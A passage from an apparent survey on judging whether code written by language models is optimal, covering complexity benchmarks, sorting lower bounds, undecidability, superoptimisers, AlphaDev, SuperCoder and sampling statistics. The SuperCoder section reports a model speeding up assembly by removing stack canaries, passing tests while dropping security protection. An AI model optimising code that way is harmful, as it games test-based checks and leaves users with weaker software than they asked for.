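The score was more informative when a task could be solved with algorithms of different complexity, such as finding the next-larger value in a search tree. In the first trial, every suggestion for that task was correct but none was optimal, while in the second at least one was optimal. The researchers did not always judge optimality by complexity, however. For one graph task, they accepted a version as optimal because it used a Python construction that was faster than an explicit loop, though only by a constant factor. They also scored the best of up to 30 suggestions, so a positive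 score is little evidence that the first suggestion a programmer would have seen was optimal.

### Which program experts and models prefer

Programmers do not always prefer the program with lower complexity, even when they know which one it is. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with both programs in a pair solving the same problem. The programs differed in complexity in 1,030 pairs, and in commenting, modularity or readability in the others. Three people from a group of 73 with software engineering experience rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The raters saw which program was labelled as more complex.

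On the complexity pairs, two experts' ratings differed by 1.67 points on average, a third of the scale. Five language models rated the same pairs, and their average distance from the experts' mean rating ranged from 1.09 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B to 1.92 for DeepSeek-GRM-16B, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.45 and GPT-5 mini at 1.71. The mean of three ratings tends to lie nearer the middle of the scale than any single rating, so distances from it tend to be smaller. A model's average distance below 1.67 is therefore not evidence that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with each other.

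Mokhova and colleagues also asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions of code, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then between two programs that matched the descriptions. Across all four kinds of pair, the two choices agreed only 25% of the time for GPT-5 mini and 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's stated preference for efficient code is therefore weak evidence about which program it would pick.

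One of the complexity pairs compared a bubble sort with early exit to a merge sort. Merge sort, which is normally O(n log n), splits a list in half, sorts each half the same way and merges the results. Two experts gave the pair a score of 1, which favours the bubble sort. The third gave it a 3, slightly favouring the merge sort because of its "predictable" O(n log n) growth. GPT-5 mini gave it a 0, the strongest preference for the bubble sort. Its stated reason was that this merge sort kept copying parts of lists and removed items with pop(0), which takes the first item from a Python list and then moves all the others up one place.

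Mokhova and colleagues cited this answer as an example of brittle reasoning that relies on superficial features or ignores known complexity bounds. But the model's claim about growth was reasonable. If nearly every item is removed from its list with pop(0), the moves add up to about n²/2, so this merge sort is O(n²), like the bubble sort. The known bound applies to textbook merge sort, and this program did not meet it.

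The model's conclusion that the bubble sort could be faster in practice is much more doubtful for long random lists. CPython moves the items in a compiled block copy, at perhaps a nanosecond or less per item, whereas each comparison in the bubble sort takes the interpreter tens of nanoseconds. The merge sort would probably be much faster, even though both programs are quadratic. On a short or sorted list, the bubble sort could well be faster.

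GPT-5 mini made a clearer mistake on another pair of programs, which find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It strongly preferred a short program that uses repeated subtraction to a longer one that uses division. For 1,000,000 and 1, repeated subtraction takes about a million steps, while division takes one or two.

### Writing code to a stated complexity

An evaluator can specify a complexity and check whether a model's program meets it, instead of asking which program the model prefers. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) does this with problems from programming contests. Its software runs a Python program on increasingly large inputs, records its time and memory use, and finds the complexity class whose curve fits best. On samples of 125 programs, its results matched human labels in 84% of cases for running time and 82% for memory.

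The time test covered 311 problems that people had solved with programs of different time complexities. A model might have to write both an O(n) and an O(n²) solution to the same problem. The strictest score required a correct program for every complexity class on the first attempt, and the best model, Qwen3 32B, reached only 6.5%. The best score on the equivalent measure for memory was 5.6%.

Models generally did worse when the prompt asked for one of the slower classes than when it asked for the fastest, so these low scores don't show a failure to write efficient code. Chambon and colleagues point out that a programmer could turn a linear solution into an O(n log n) one by adding a pointless sort. Failing when such an easy method was available suggests that the models were poor at reasoning about complexity, but few users need a deliberately slower program.

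The score for the fastest class alone is more relevant to a demand for optimised code. Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra did best, with 51.8% on the first attempt. Without a complexity requirement, it wrote correct programs 80.0% of the time. Many of its correct programs were probably slower than the fastest class, though errors in the automatic labels may explain some of the gap. The "fastest class" was only the fastest found among the human solutions for each problem.

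Chambon and colleagues then compared programs in the same complexity class, using the coefficient of the fitted curve. If two programs take roughly 2n and 5n microseconds, both are O(n), but the first has the lower coefficient. They took each model's best result from 20 attempts and ranked it among human solutions in the same class. On the problems all the leading models solved, Qwen3 32B's programs had lower coefficients than about 80% of the human ones.

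*AlgoBench* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested newer models on contest problems, each altered so that its original solution would fail. For example, raising the maximum input size from 2,000 to 200,000 makes a quadratic program too slow. GPT-5.4 solved 92.3% of the original problems on the first attempt but only 55.8% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

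The researchers also checked whether correct programs met a target complexity. They examined the structure of the code, looked for signs of the expected algorithm and measured how running time grew.

| Model | Altered problems solved within five attempts | Correct and within the target time complexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 60.9% |

The second column of percentages needs some caution. Song and colleagues define it as a share of all submissions, but Claude Opus 4.5's 60.9% is higher than its first-attempt success rate, which would be impossible if both figures covered the same submissions. They compare this percentage with the five-attempt score, and the gap between the two suggests that some solutions passed the tests with a slower algorithm than the problem required.

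When Song and colleagues raised the limit on input size in steps from 2,000 to 200,000, success fell most between 10,000 and 50,000, where many quadratic programs began to time out. A program that compares every pair makes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 items and 1.25 billion for 50,000. Many of these slow programs would pass tests that stop at 10,000 items.

Measurements of growth can also miss small differences in complexity. When the input grows from a thousand to a million items, the running time of an O(n) program increases a thousandfold and the running time of an O(n log n) program increases two-thousandfold. Over that range, n log n grows about as fast as n^1.1. AlgoBench's timing check allows the measured exponent to exceed the target by 0.15, so an O(n log n) program could pass a check for O(n). When Song and colleagues judged 280 labelled programs by running time alone,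 their results matched the labels only 74.5% of the time.

The targets came from reference solutions. The researchers confirmed that each solution gave correct answers and ran within its stated complexity, but they did not prove that this complexity was the lowest possible.

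## What can be proved about the fastest program

For most tasks, no program runs in exactly the number of steps proved to be the minimum (the lower bound). Programs that sort by comparisons come close to their lower bound, which takes only a few lines to prove.

### Why sorting 1,000 items takes 8,530 comparisons

A program that sorts three different items, and can learn their order only by comparing two at a time, needs at least three comparisons for some starting orders. The items can start in 3! = 6 orders, and each needs a different rearrangement. Two comparisons with two possible results each produce at most four sequences of results, so at least two orders must produce the same sequence. A program that stopped there would rearrange those two orders in the same way and get at least one of them wrong.

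A decision tree extends the argument to lists of any length. Each branching point in the tree is a comparison, each branch is one of its two results, and each end point is the rearrangement that the program then makes. If no path contains more than k comparisons, the tree has at most 2ᵏ end points. Sorting n different items requires n! of them, so

2ᵏ ≥ n!, and therefore k ≥ log₂(n!).

For 1,000 items, log₂(n!) is about 8,529.4, so every comparison sort makes at least 8,530 comparisons on some list. In general, at least half of the numbers multiplied together in n! are at least n/2, so log₂(n!) is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2). The worst case of every comparison sort therefore grows at least as fast as n log n.

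Known programs come close to this bound. On 1,000 items, merge sort makes at most 8,977 comparisons, and a method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 makes at most 8,641. The lowest possible worst case is therefore between 8,530 and 8,641. The average over all starting orders must also be at least 8,529.4, so quicksort's average of 10,986 is about 29% above that limit. Timsort makes only 999 comparisons on a sorted list, which is consistent with the proof because a tree can have a few short paths if others are longer.

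### What the sorting bound leaves out

Radix sort avoids the bound because it never compares two items. To sort six-digit numbers, it puts each number into one of 1,000 piles according to its last three digits and gathers the piles in order. It then does the same with the first three digits, keeping the numbers within each pile in their existing order, and the list is sorted. Sorting a million numbers this way takes two million placements, whereas a comparison sort needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case.

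The duplicate checkers from the earlier example differ in the same way. A program that uses only comparisons can't be sure that all the numbers are different until it has compared every pair of neighbours in the sorted order, since any pair it skipped might be equal. Those comparisons determine the whole order, so the bound of log₂(n!) applies again. On a million numbers, the sorting program was close to the best that comparisons allow, but the hash table was still faster because it calculates a storage position from each number, which a comparison sort cannot do.

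The bound also applies to the number of comparisons, not the running time. The same sorting method can be far slower in Python than in Java. The Ford–Johnson method makes very few comparisons but has little practical use, partly because deciding what to compare and moving items into place take extra work. To turn 8,530 comparisons into a minimum time, you would need to know how quickly a particular machine can compare two items and how many comparisons it can do at once. Evaluators can estimate a minimum time for some GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, from the hardware's peak speeds.

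### Why no procedure can optimise every program

A general-purpose optimiser would have to determine whether two programs do the same thing, and no procedure can do this for every pair of programs. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually finish.

Turing's argument is by contradiction. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program finishes when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. H's output is therefore wrong when D is given its own text, so H cannot exist.

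For any program P, we can build a program Q that takes a whole number n, runs P for n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it has not. If P never finishes, Q is equivalent to a program whose only instruction is "return 0". If P finishes after 5,000 steps, the two programs agree for every n below 5,000 and differ from then on. A procedure that could always decide whether two programs are equivalent could therefore decide whether a given program ever finishes, and Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program.

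A perfect optimiser, which always returns the fastest program equivalent to the one it receives, would also let us determine whether P finishes. Suppose "return 0" takes a single step. Given Q, the optimiser would return a program that starts with "return 0" if P never finishes, and some other program if P does finish. We could tell which by reading the first instruction.

For some cost measures, no test can even check whether a given program is the best. If the cost is the length of the program's text, for example, the test would have to recognise every program that has no shorter equivalent. A programmer could then write a search that tries longer and longer programs until one of more than a million characters passes the test, and then runs that program. The search, including the code of the test, might take 10,000 characters. It would be a much shorter program that does the same thing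 as the one it found, so the test must have been wrong.

### Functions with no fastest program

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another computes it exponentially faster on all but a finite number of inputs. If the first takes T steps, the second takes at most log₂ T, and a third takes at most log₂ log₂ T.

A simplified version of the construction starts with a numbered list of all programs and a fast-growing sequence, h, in which each term is 2 to the power of the one before (1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on). To compute the function f at n, it checks which of the first n programs finish on input n within h(n − i) steps, where i is the program's number. It selects the lowest-numbered of these that hasn't been crossed off the list, makes f(n) different from that program's output and crosses the program off.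 If there is no such program, f(n) is 0.

A program that computes f never leaves the list, so if its number is i, it must take more than h(n − i) steps on every sufficiently large n. The obvious way to compute f repeats the search and spends most of its time simulating the lowest-numbered programs, which have the largest allowances. But a finite table can record when any of the first k programs leave the list. A program with this table built in doesn't have to simulate them, and it takes fewer than h(n − k) steps on large inputs. Choosing k = i + 1 makes it exponentially faster than program i, and a larger k makes it faster still.

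No procedure can supply all these tables, because a program still on the list might leave it later or stay forever. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* calls the sequence of faster and faster programs incomputable and notes that the programs also get longer. Blum's function is artificial, and the theorem gives no reason to think that sorting or any other everyday task behaves this way.

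A milder speedup applies much more widely on Turing machines, the idealised computers that theorists often use. A designer can pack several symbols into one and so divide the number of steps by almost any constant, apart from the time needed to read the input. A real processor handles a fixed number of bits at a time, which limits this trick.

### Universal search

In the 1970s Leonid Levin described a program whose running time grows with the input at the same rate as the fastest program's, for any task whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs every possible program side by side, giving a program of l bits about 1/2ˡ of the time, and stops as soon as one produces a correct answer. If the fastest program is l bits long and takes T steps, Levin's takes roughly 2ˡ × T steps, and the factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the input.

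The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the input, so it does not affect asymptotic complexity. But for a program of only 125 bytes (1,000 bits), the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

Marcus Hutter's algorithm, from *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, reduces the factor to 5 and also covers tasks whose answers are hard to check. It needs a correct program to start from, however slow. It spends about a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs in a formal system for those showing that a program p gives the same results and takes at most t(x) steps on input x. It spends another tenth calculating these time limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

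The algorithm runs the chosen program for 1 step, then starts again for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until it finishes. These attempts add up to at most four times the program's own running time, and since they get only 80% of the total time, the factor is 4/0.8 = 5. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the full running time as

5t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c,

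where d and c depend on the program p but not on the input.

The difficulty is c, which includes the time to find the proof. The number of candidate proofs doubles with every extra bit, so a 1,000-bit proof could take around 10³⁰¹ steps to find. Hutter's algorithm is also compatible with Blum's theorem, because it considers only programs with a proof of correctness and a proved time limit.

### Proving that one program is optimal

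These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for every program, but they don't rule out proving that a particular program is optimal. Similarly, anyone can see that a loop that counts to ten will finish, despite Turing's result.

A program that finds the largest of n different numbers can be proved to use the fewest possible comparisons. Every number except the largest must turn out smaller in at least one comparison, because otherwise it could still be the largest. Each comparison has only one smaller number, so a program that uses comparisons must make at least n − 1 of them. A program that keeps the largest number found so far and compares it with each remaining number makes exactly n − 1 comparisons, so no comparison-based program can make fewer on any list.

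Equivalence is also decidable when the programs are simple enough. A short piece of machine code with no loops always finishes, and if it takes one 64-bit number as input, it has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. That is too many to try one by one, but it is finite, so a procedure can in principle decide whether two such programs are equivalent.

### Searching all short programs

Superoptimisation is the search for the best sequence of machine instructions for a given job, measured by something such as length or running time. An ordinary compiler applies a fixed set of improvements, which don't guarantee the best possible result. Massalin's 1987 superoptimiser took a chosen subset of a processor's instructions and tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on.

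The superoptimiser checks candidates in two stages. It first runs each one on a few inputs, which eliminates nearly all the wrong ones within a test or two. The few that pass need a stricter check. Modern tools turn the original code and the candidate into a logical formula that is true if some input makes their outputs differ, and a program called a solver looks for such an input. If the solver proves that there is none, the two pieces of code are equivalent.

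Massalin's best-known result is a four-instruction program that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Programmers would normally write this with tests and jumps, but the program that the search found uses neither. It doubles the number, which moves the sign into a one-bit flag in the processor, and then computes the answer from that flag by arithmetic. If a search has eliminated every shorter sequence, the first one to pass the full check is provably the shortest that can be built from the instructions the search included. The shortest sequence is not always the fastest, because some instructions take longer than others.

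The number of candidates limits exhaustive search to short programs. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 6 million sequences of four and 10¹⁷ sequences of ten. At a billion tests a second, testing every sequence of four would take a few milliseconds, every sequence of ten about three years, and every sequence of twelve nearly 8,000 years. Massalin reached about twelve instructions only by using a smaller set of instructions and ruling out many sequences in advance.

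STOKE, a superoptimiser from 2013, can handle longer code than an exhaustive search can because it doesn't try every possible program. It makes random changes to a program, such as replacing or swapping instructions, and scores the result on correctness and estimated speed. It keeps changes that improve the score and some that worsen it, so that it doesn't settle too early on a program that small changes can't improve. A solver then checks the final program. For one routine used in cryptography, STOKE's code was about 1.6 times as fast as the GCC compiler's, but a random search cannot prove that no faster program exists.

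Exhaustive search has also produced proofs about sorting networks. A network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two set positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Because the steps never depend on earlier results, a network can need more comparisons than an ordinary program.

| Items | Lower bound from the decision tree | Fewest comparisons, ordinary program | Fewest comparisons, sorting network |
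|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 29 |
| 12 | 29 | 30 | 39 |

One can check a sorting network by running it on every list of zeros and ones, because a network that sorts all of those lists sorts every list. Proving that no smaller network exists is much harder. The minimum for nine items is 25 steps, and proving this means ruling out about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 24 steps. Researchers did this by computer in 2014. Whenever one partial network was at least as useful as another after relabelling the positions, they discarded the other, so they never had to keep more than a million at once. A proof for 11 and 12 items followed a few years later.

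The row for 12 items also shows that a lower bound can be correct but too low. The decision tree gives a lower bound of 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s found that 29 are not enough.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, an AI system that searched for short sorting routines in machine code. AlphaDev built each routine one instruction at a time, as if making moves in a game, and learned from rewards for correct output and speed. Its routine for three items had 17 instructions, down from the previous best of 18, and its routine for five items had 42, down from 46.

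The saving in the three-item routine came from a step that found the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C, so the routine only had to find the smaller of A and B. DeepMind's routines became part of a widely used C++ library. DeepMind reported that they made sorting up to 70% faster for short lists and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. Much of the gain on short lists probably came from removing jumps, which the library's previous routines used, rather than from saving an instruction or two.

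Within weeks of AlphaDev's results, Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three items. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later returned to systematic enumeration, with better ways of discarding hopeless candidates, and found routines of the same kind in much less time than AlphaDev had needed. AlphaDev's routines had been the best known, but that did not mean they were the best possible.

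### SuperCoder and longer programs

In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied language models to much longer pieces of machine code. They collected 8,072 contest programs written in C and compiled them with GCC's -O3 setting, which applies most of its speed optimisations. The resulting assembly code, a readable form of machine code, averaged 130 lines and included loops. Problems in earlier superoptimisation collections had 2 to 15 instructions and no loops. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10²²¹ sequences of 130 lines.

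Each model received the C program and the compiler's output, and had to write faster assembly code. Wei and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by reinforcement learning. The reward was zero if a program failed any test and otherwise equalled its speedup over the compiler's version. The results below are for 200 programs that the researchers kept out of training. A wrong or slower program counted as a speedup of 1, since a user could keep the compiler's version.

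| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 |
| SuperCoder (the trained model) | 95.0% | 1.46 |

Choosing the fastest of eight samples raised SuperCoder's average speedup from 1.46 to 1.93. A typical single sample was therefore well short of the best program the same model could write. The experiment does not show how much faster a program could be than the best of these samples.

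The improvement is solid evidence that compilers, even at their best setting, produce code that could be much faster. The evidence that the optimised programs are equivalent to the originals is weaker than in earlier superoptimisers, because Wei and colleagues relied on tests. Existing tools for proving equivalence could not handle such complex code. On average, the tests ran 96.2% of the lines and 87.3% of the branches in a program.

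Some of the changes also make it unclear what counts as the same program. Wei and colleagues found nine kinds of change in Claude Opus 4's faster programs, including the removal of stack canaries. These are values that a compiler places in memory so that a program can detect certain errors and attacks that overwrite memory. A program without them runs slightly faster and gives the same output on every ordinary test, but it lacks that protection. Whether it belongs in the candidate set depends on whether the user wanted the protection.

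### A barrier that was not a lower bound

An algorithm can be the fastest known for a task for decades before someone finds a faster one. Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. It repeatedly takes the nearest unprocessed point and updates the distances to that point's neighbours. With a suitable data structure, it takes O(m + n log n) time for n points and m connections.

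The algorithm processes the points in order of distance, so it also sorts them. Many researchers therefore believed that the n log n time needed for sorting was also a lower limit for the shortest-path task. But the task requires only the distances, and nobody had proved that a program must sort the points to compute those distances.

*Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that takes O(m log^(2/3) n) time on a network with n points and m connections. This grows more slowly than the time Dijkstra's algorithm takes when the network has few connections per point. Dijkstra's algorithm keeps a frontier of points to be processed, and most of the sorting work comes from finding the nearest point in a large frontier. The new algorithm first updates distances outwards from the whole frontier for k rounds, without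 sorting. This settles every point whose shortest route from the frontier has at most k connections. Each remaining point depends on a frontier point with at least k points on routes leading out from it. There can't be many such frontier points, and only they go on to the next stage.

Improvements followed in 2026. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Roditty and Kadria, 2026) lists the records and adds one for undirected networks, in which every connection works both ways. The last column of the table shows each formula divided by n for a network of a million points with few connections, using base 2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors.

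| Algorithm | Networks | Time for few connections | Value for a million points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra's | Directed | n log n | 19.9 |
| 2023 | Undirected | n (log n)^(1/2) (log log n)^(1/2) | 9.3 |
| 2025 | Directed | n (log n)^(2/3) | 7.4 |
| 2026 | Directed | n (log n)^(1/2) (log log n)^(1/2) | 9.3 |
| Roditty and Kadria, 2026 | Undirected | n (log n)^(1/2) (log log n)^(1/4) (log log log n)^(1/4) | 7.8 |

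For directed networks, the 2026 formula gives a higher value than the 2025 formula it replaced until the network has about 10²⁹⁵ points. The algorithms' real constant factors could move that crossover a long way, and they could also make Dijkstra's algorithm faster on every network that people use. A code model that writes Dijkstra's algorithm today may therefore still be writing the fastest practical program, even though newer algorithms have better asymptotic bounds.

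Dijkstra's algorithm also remains optimal when the output must list the points in order of distance. Duan and colleagues note that other researchers had already proved this. All these results assume that a program can only add and compare the lengths of connections. For undirected networks whose lengths are whole numbers, a linear-time algorithm has been available since 1999.

### Linear programming and multiplication

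AI systems overturned several more records in 2026. One was in linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under a set of linear limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from its materials. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts explains that efficient algorithms had existed since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic operations they needed could grow with the number of digits in the data. The number of operations in a strongly polynomial algorithm depends only on the number of variables and limits, and stays below a fixed power of those numbers.

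Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was one of the main open questions in optimisation. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI published such an algorithm on 24 November 2026.

On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the simplex method, a popular way of solving linear programming problems. The possible solutions to such a problem form a many-sided shape, and the textbook simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The disproof shows that on some shapes even the shortest path is longer than any polynomial allows, so no choice of path can make the textbook method efficient on every problem.

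That lower bound applies to a very particular set of programs. Huiberts points out that practical simplex programs don't follow the textbook method exactly, and that a version which slightly alters the limits runs in polynomial time. The smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

The gap between theory and practice is even wider for multiplication. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists, among OpenAI's results from October, an algorithm that multiplies n-digit whole numbers in less than O(n log n) time, a barrier it dates to the 1960s. It gives the running time as roughly O(n log^0.9999999999999 n). Ignoring constant factors, the new formula is lower by less than one part in a trillion for numbers with a billion binary digits. An n log n program is therefore no longer asymptotically optimal, but the difference is too small for its users to notice.

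### Lower bounds that appeared and disappeared

Many lower bounds depend on an unproved assumption, so a new proof can strengthen or remove many of them at once. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a computer-checked version. According to Aaronson, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would provide one for a huge class of other problems, which most researchers believe is impossible.

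Suppose a city wants to put cameras at road junctions so that every road has one at an end, using as few cameras as possible. A simple program picks a road with no camera, puts one at each end, and repeats until every road is covered. The roads it picks never share a junction, so any plan needs at least one camera for each of them. The program therefore never uses more than twice the minimum. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, the simple program's guarantee is therefore essentially the best that any efficient program can offer. Before October, this conclusion also depended on the Unique Games Conjecture.

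Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had been the basis for a family of lower bounds. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that solving a satisfiability problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Such a problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. OpenAI's algorithm solves these problems in less than exponential time.

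This affects the task of computing edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Textbook programs take quadratic time. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that a substantially faster program would contradict a stronger version of the hypothesis, so programmers had good reason to stop looking for one. Both versions are now known to be false. The quadratic program might still be the best possible, but that argument no longer supports this conclusion.

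The refutation doesn't make any satisfiability problem easier in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large.

Even a major new lower bound can be far below the number of operations the best known method needs. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products of its entries, like the determinant without the minus signs. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that calculating it with additions and multiplications takes more than polynomially many operations. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the stronger bound, Anthropic's, as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) for an n × n table. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. If the unstated constant is 1 and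 the logarithm is natural, the bound for a table with 1,000 rows is about half a million operations, while the best known method needs about 10³⁰¹.

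## The best program a model could have produced

Useful lower bounds are rare, so an evaluator can seldom show that a program is the fastest correct one. It is easier to ask whether the model that wrote the program could have written a faster one.

### Why the likeliest program can be slow

A code model tends to reproduce whatever was common in its training data. Suppose a model writing a prime test has to choose the upper limit of its loop. It gives a probability of 60% to a token that leads to the slower limit, n − 2, and 40% to one that leads to the faster limit, √n. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so it produces the slow program every time, and even a hundred runs would not show that the model can write the fast one. Under ordinary sampling, four programs in ten are fast.

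Later training often rewards a model for programs that pass tests. If both prime-checking programs pass, they earn the same reward, so this training does nothing to make the fast one more likely. *Code-Optimise* (Gee, Gritta and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training of code models as having "no regard for runtime". SuperCoder is an exception because its training gave larger rewards for larger speedups.

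How often code appears in the training data only partly explains what models generate. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared buggy code with corrected versions of the same code. The training data contained fewer of the bugs than of the fixes overall, yet the models generated the buggy versions much more often. The fixes still scored higher on one measure, the probability of the least likely token in the code.

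Probability is also a weak guide to which sample is best. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Codex on correct standalone functions, and it solved 37.7% of HumanEval's problems with one sample. When they drew 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% if they kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token and 77.5% if they used the tests to pick one. These figures measure correctness, but if log-probability often fails to identify a correct program, it is unlikely to reliably identify the fastest one.

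### Buggy examples in the prompt

Chen and colleagues also showed that a model can write worse code than it is able to. They wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 HumanEval problems. The bugs were common ones, such as a loop that stops one step early, and the code usually ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. They then tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 problems. Some prompts began with three correct solutions to other problems, some with three buggy ones, and some with no examples.

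The models wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. They also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so an ordinary prompt did not produce the best code they could write.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the models were capable of better code, because they produced it when the examples were good. Another explanation is that the buggy examples confused the models and left them unable to write good code. The researchers thought this unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub contains plenty of code with similar mistakes. Their argument is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

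Newer models behave similarly. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on code where programmers had once made mistakes and found that the models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code. Of the bugs they wrote, 44% were identical to the original programmer's.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer counterpart to the Codex experiment, using coding agents, which are models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands. In each of 20 tasks, the researchers removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked an agent to write it again. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it had a security flaw.

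All five agents did worse when the similar code was flawed. The share of attempts that compiled and avoided the flaw fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised those figures to 100% and 68%. When the agents wrote a new web service that did not depend on the existing code, flawed neighbouring services lowered the success rate by only 3.4 points, compared with having no neighbours.

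Sun and colleagues then asked three of the agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review their own flawed code. The agents identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. They also mentioned following the flawed example about three quarters of the time when asked, in a separate conversation, why they had written the code that way. This is good evidence that the agents often had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. But finding a bug when asked to look for one is easier than avoiding it while writing, so the review rates probably overstate how often the agents could have avoided the flaw unprompted.

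Untidy code does not have the same effect. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi, 2026) compared pairs of projects that behaved identically but differed in how clean their code was. Across 660 trials, the agent Claude Code had the same pass rate on both but used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on the cleaner code.

None of these experiments measured speed. An evaluator could adapt them by filling the prompt with slow but correct programs in one run and fast ones in another, then comparing the speed of the code the model writes. If the code were faster after the fast examples, the model would have shown that it could do better than it did after the slow ones.

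### How many samples it takes

Suppose an evaluator has one program from a model and wants to know whether the model could have written a faster one. The evaluator draws more samples with the same prompt and settings, and each has a probability p of being both correct and faster. The chance that n samples all fail to beat the program is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one faster program, n must therefore satisfy

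1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| How often a faster program appears | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A hundred samples are not enough for a program that appears 1% of the time. They would miss it 37% of the time.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on p when no faster program is found. If 100 samples contain nothing faster, the largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of this result solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. That p is 2.95%, so almost 3% of samples could still be faster. For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n, so 1,000 samples without a faster program lower it to about 0.3%. If programmers sent the same request 100,000 times a day, a rate of 0.3% would still produce 300 faster programs a day.

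If n + 1 independent samples all have different running times, each is equally likely to be the fastest, so the last one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a new record. After 100 samples, the next has about a 1% chance. Over the next 900 samples, the expected number of new records is 1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/1,000, or about 2.3. Ties would lower these numbers. The calculation doesn't give the size of an improvement, which could be 1%, or a hundredfold if a rare sample uses a better algorithm.

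The best sample therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If the fastest of 100 samples has a speedup of 4, the model can reach at least 4, but the samples don't establish an upper limit. The calculations also apply only to the prompt and settings that the evaluator used, since a different prompt could make a rare program common.

### ENAMEL and eff@k

Qiu and colleagues designed a score for the best of several samples. Their benchmark, ENAMEL, consists of the 142 HumanEval problems for which they wrote stronger tests. They left out the other 22 because the solutions' running time does not grow with the input.

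The tests for each problem have several levels with increasingly large inputs. If T is the time limit, t is the program's slowest time on a level's tests and t* is the reference solution's slowest time, the program's score on that level is

max(0, T − t) / (T − t*).

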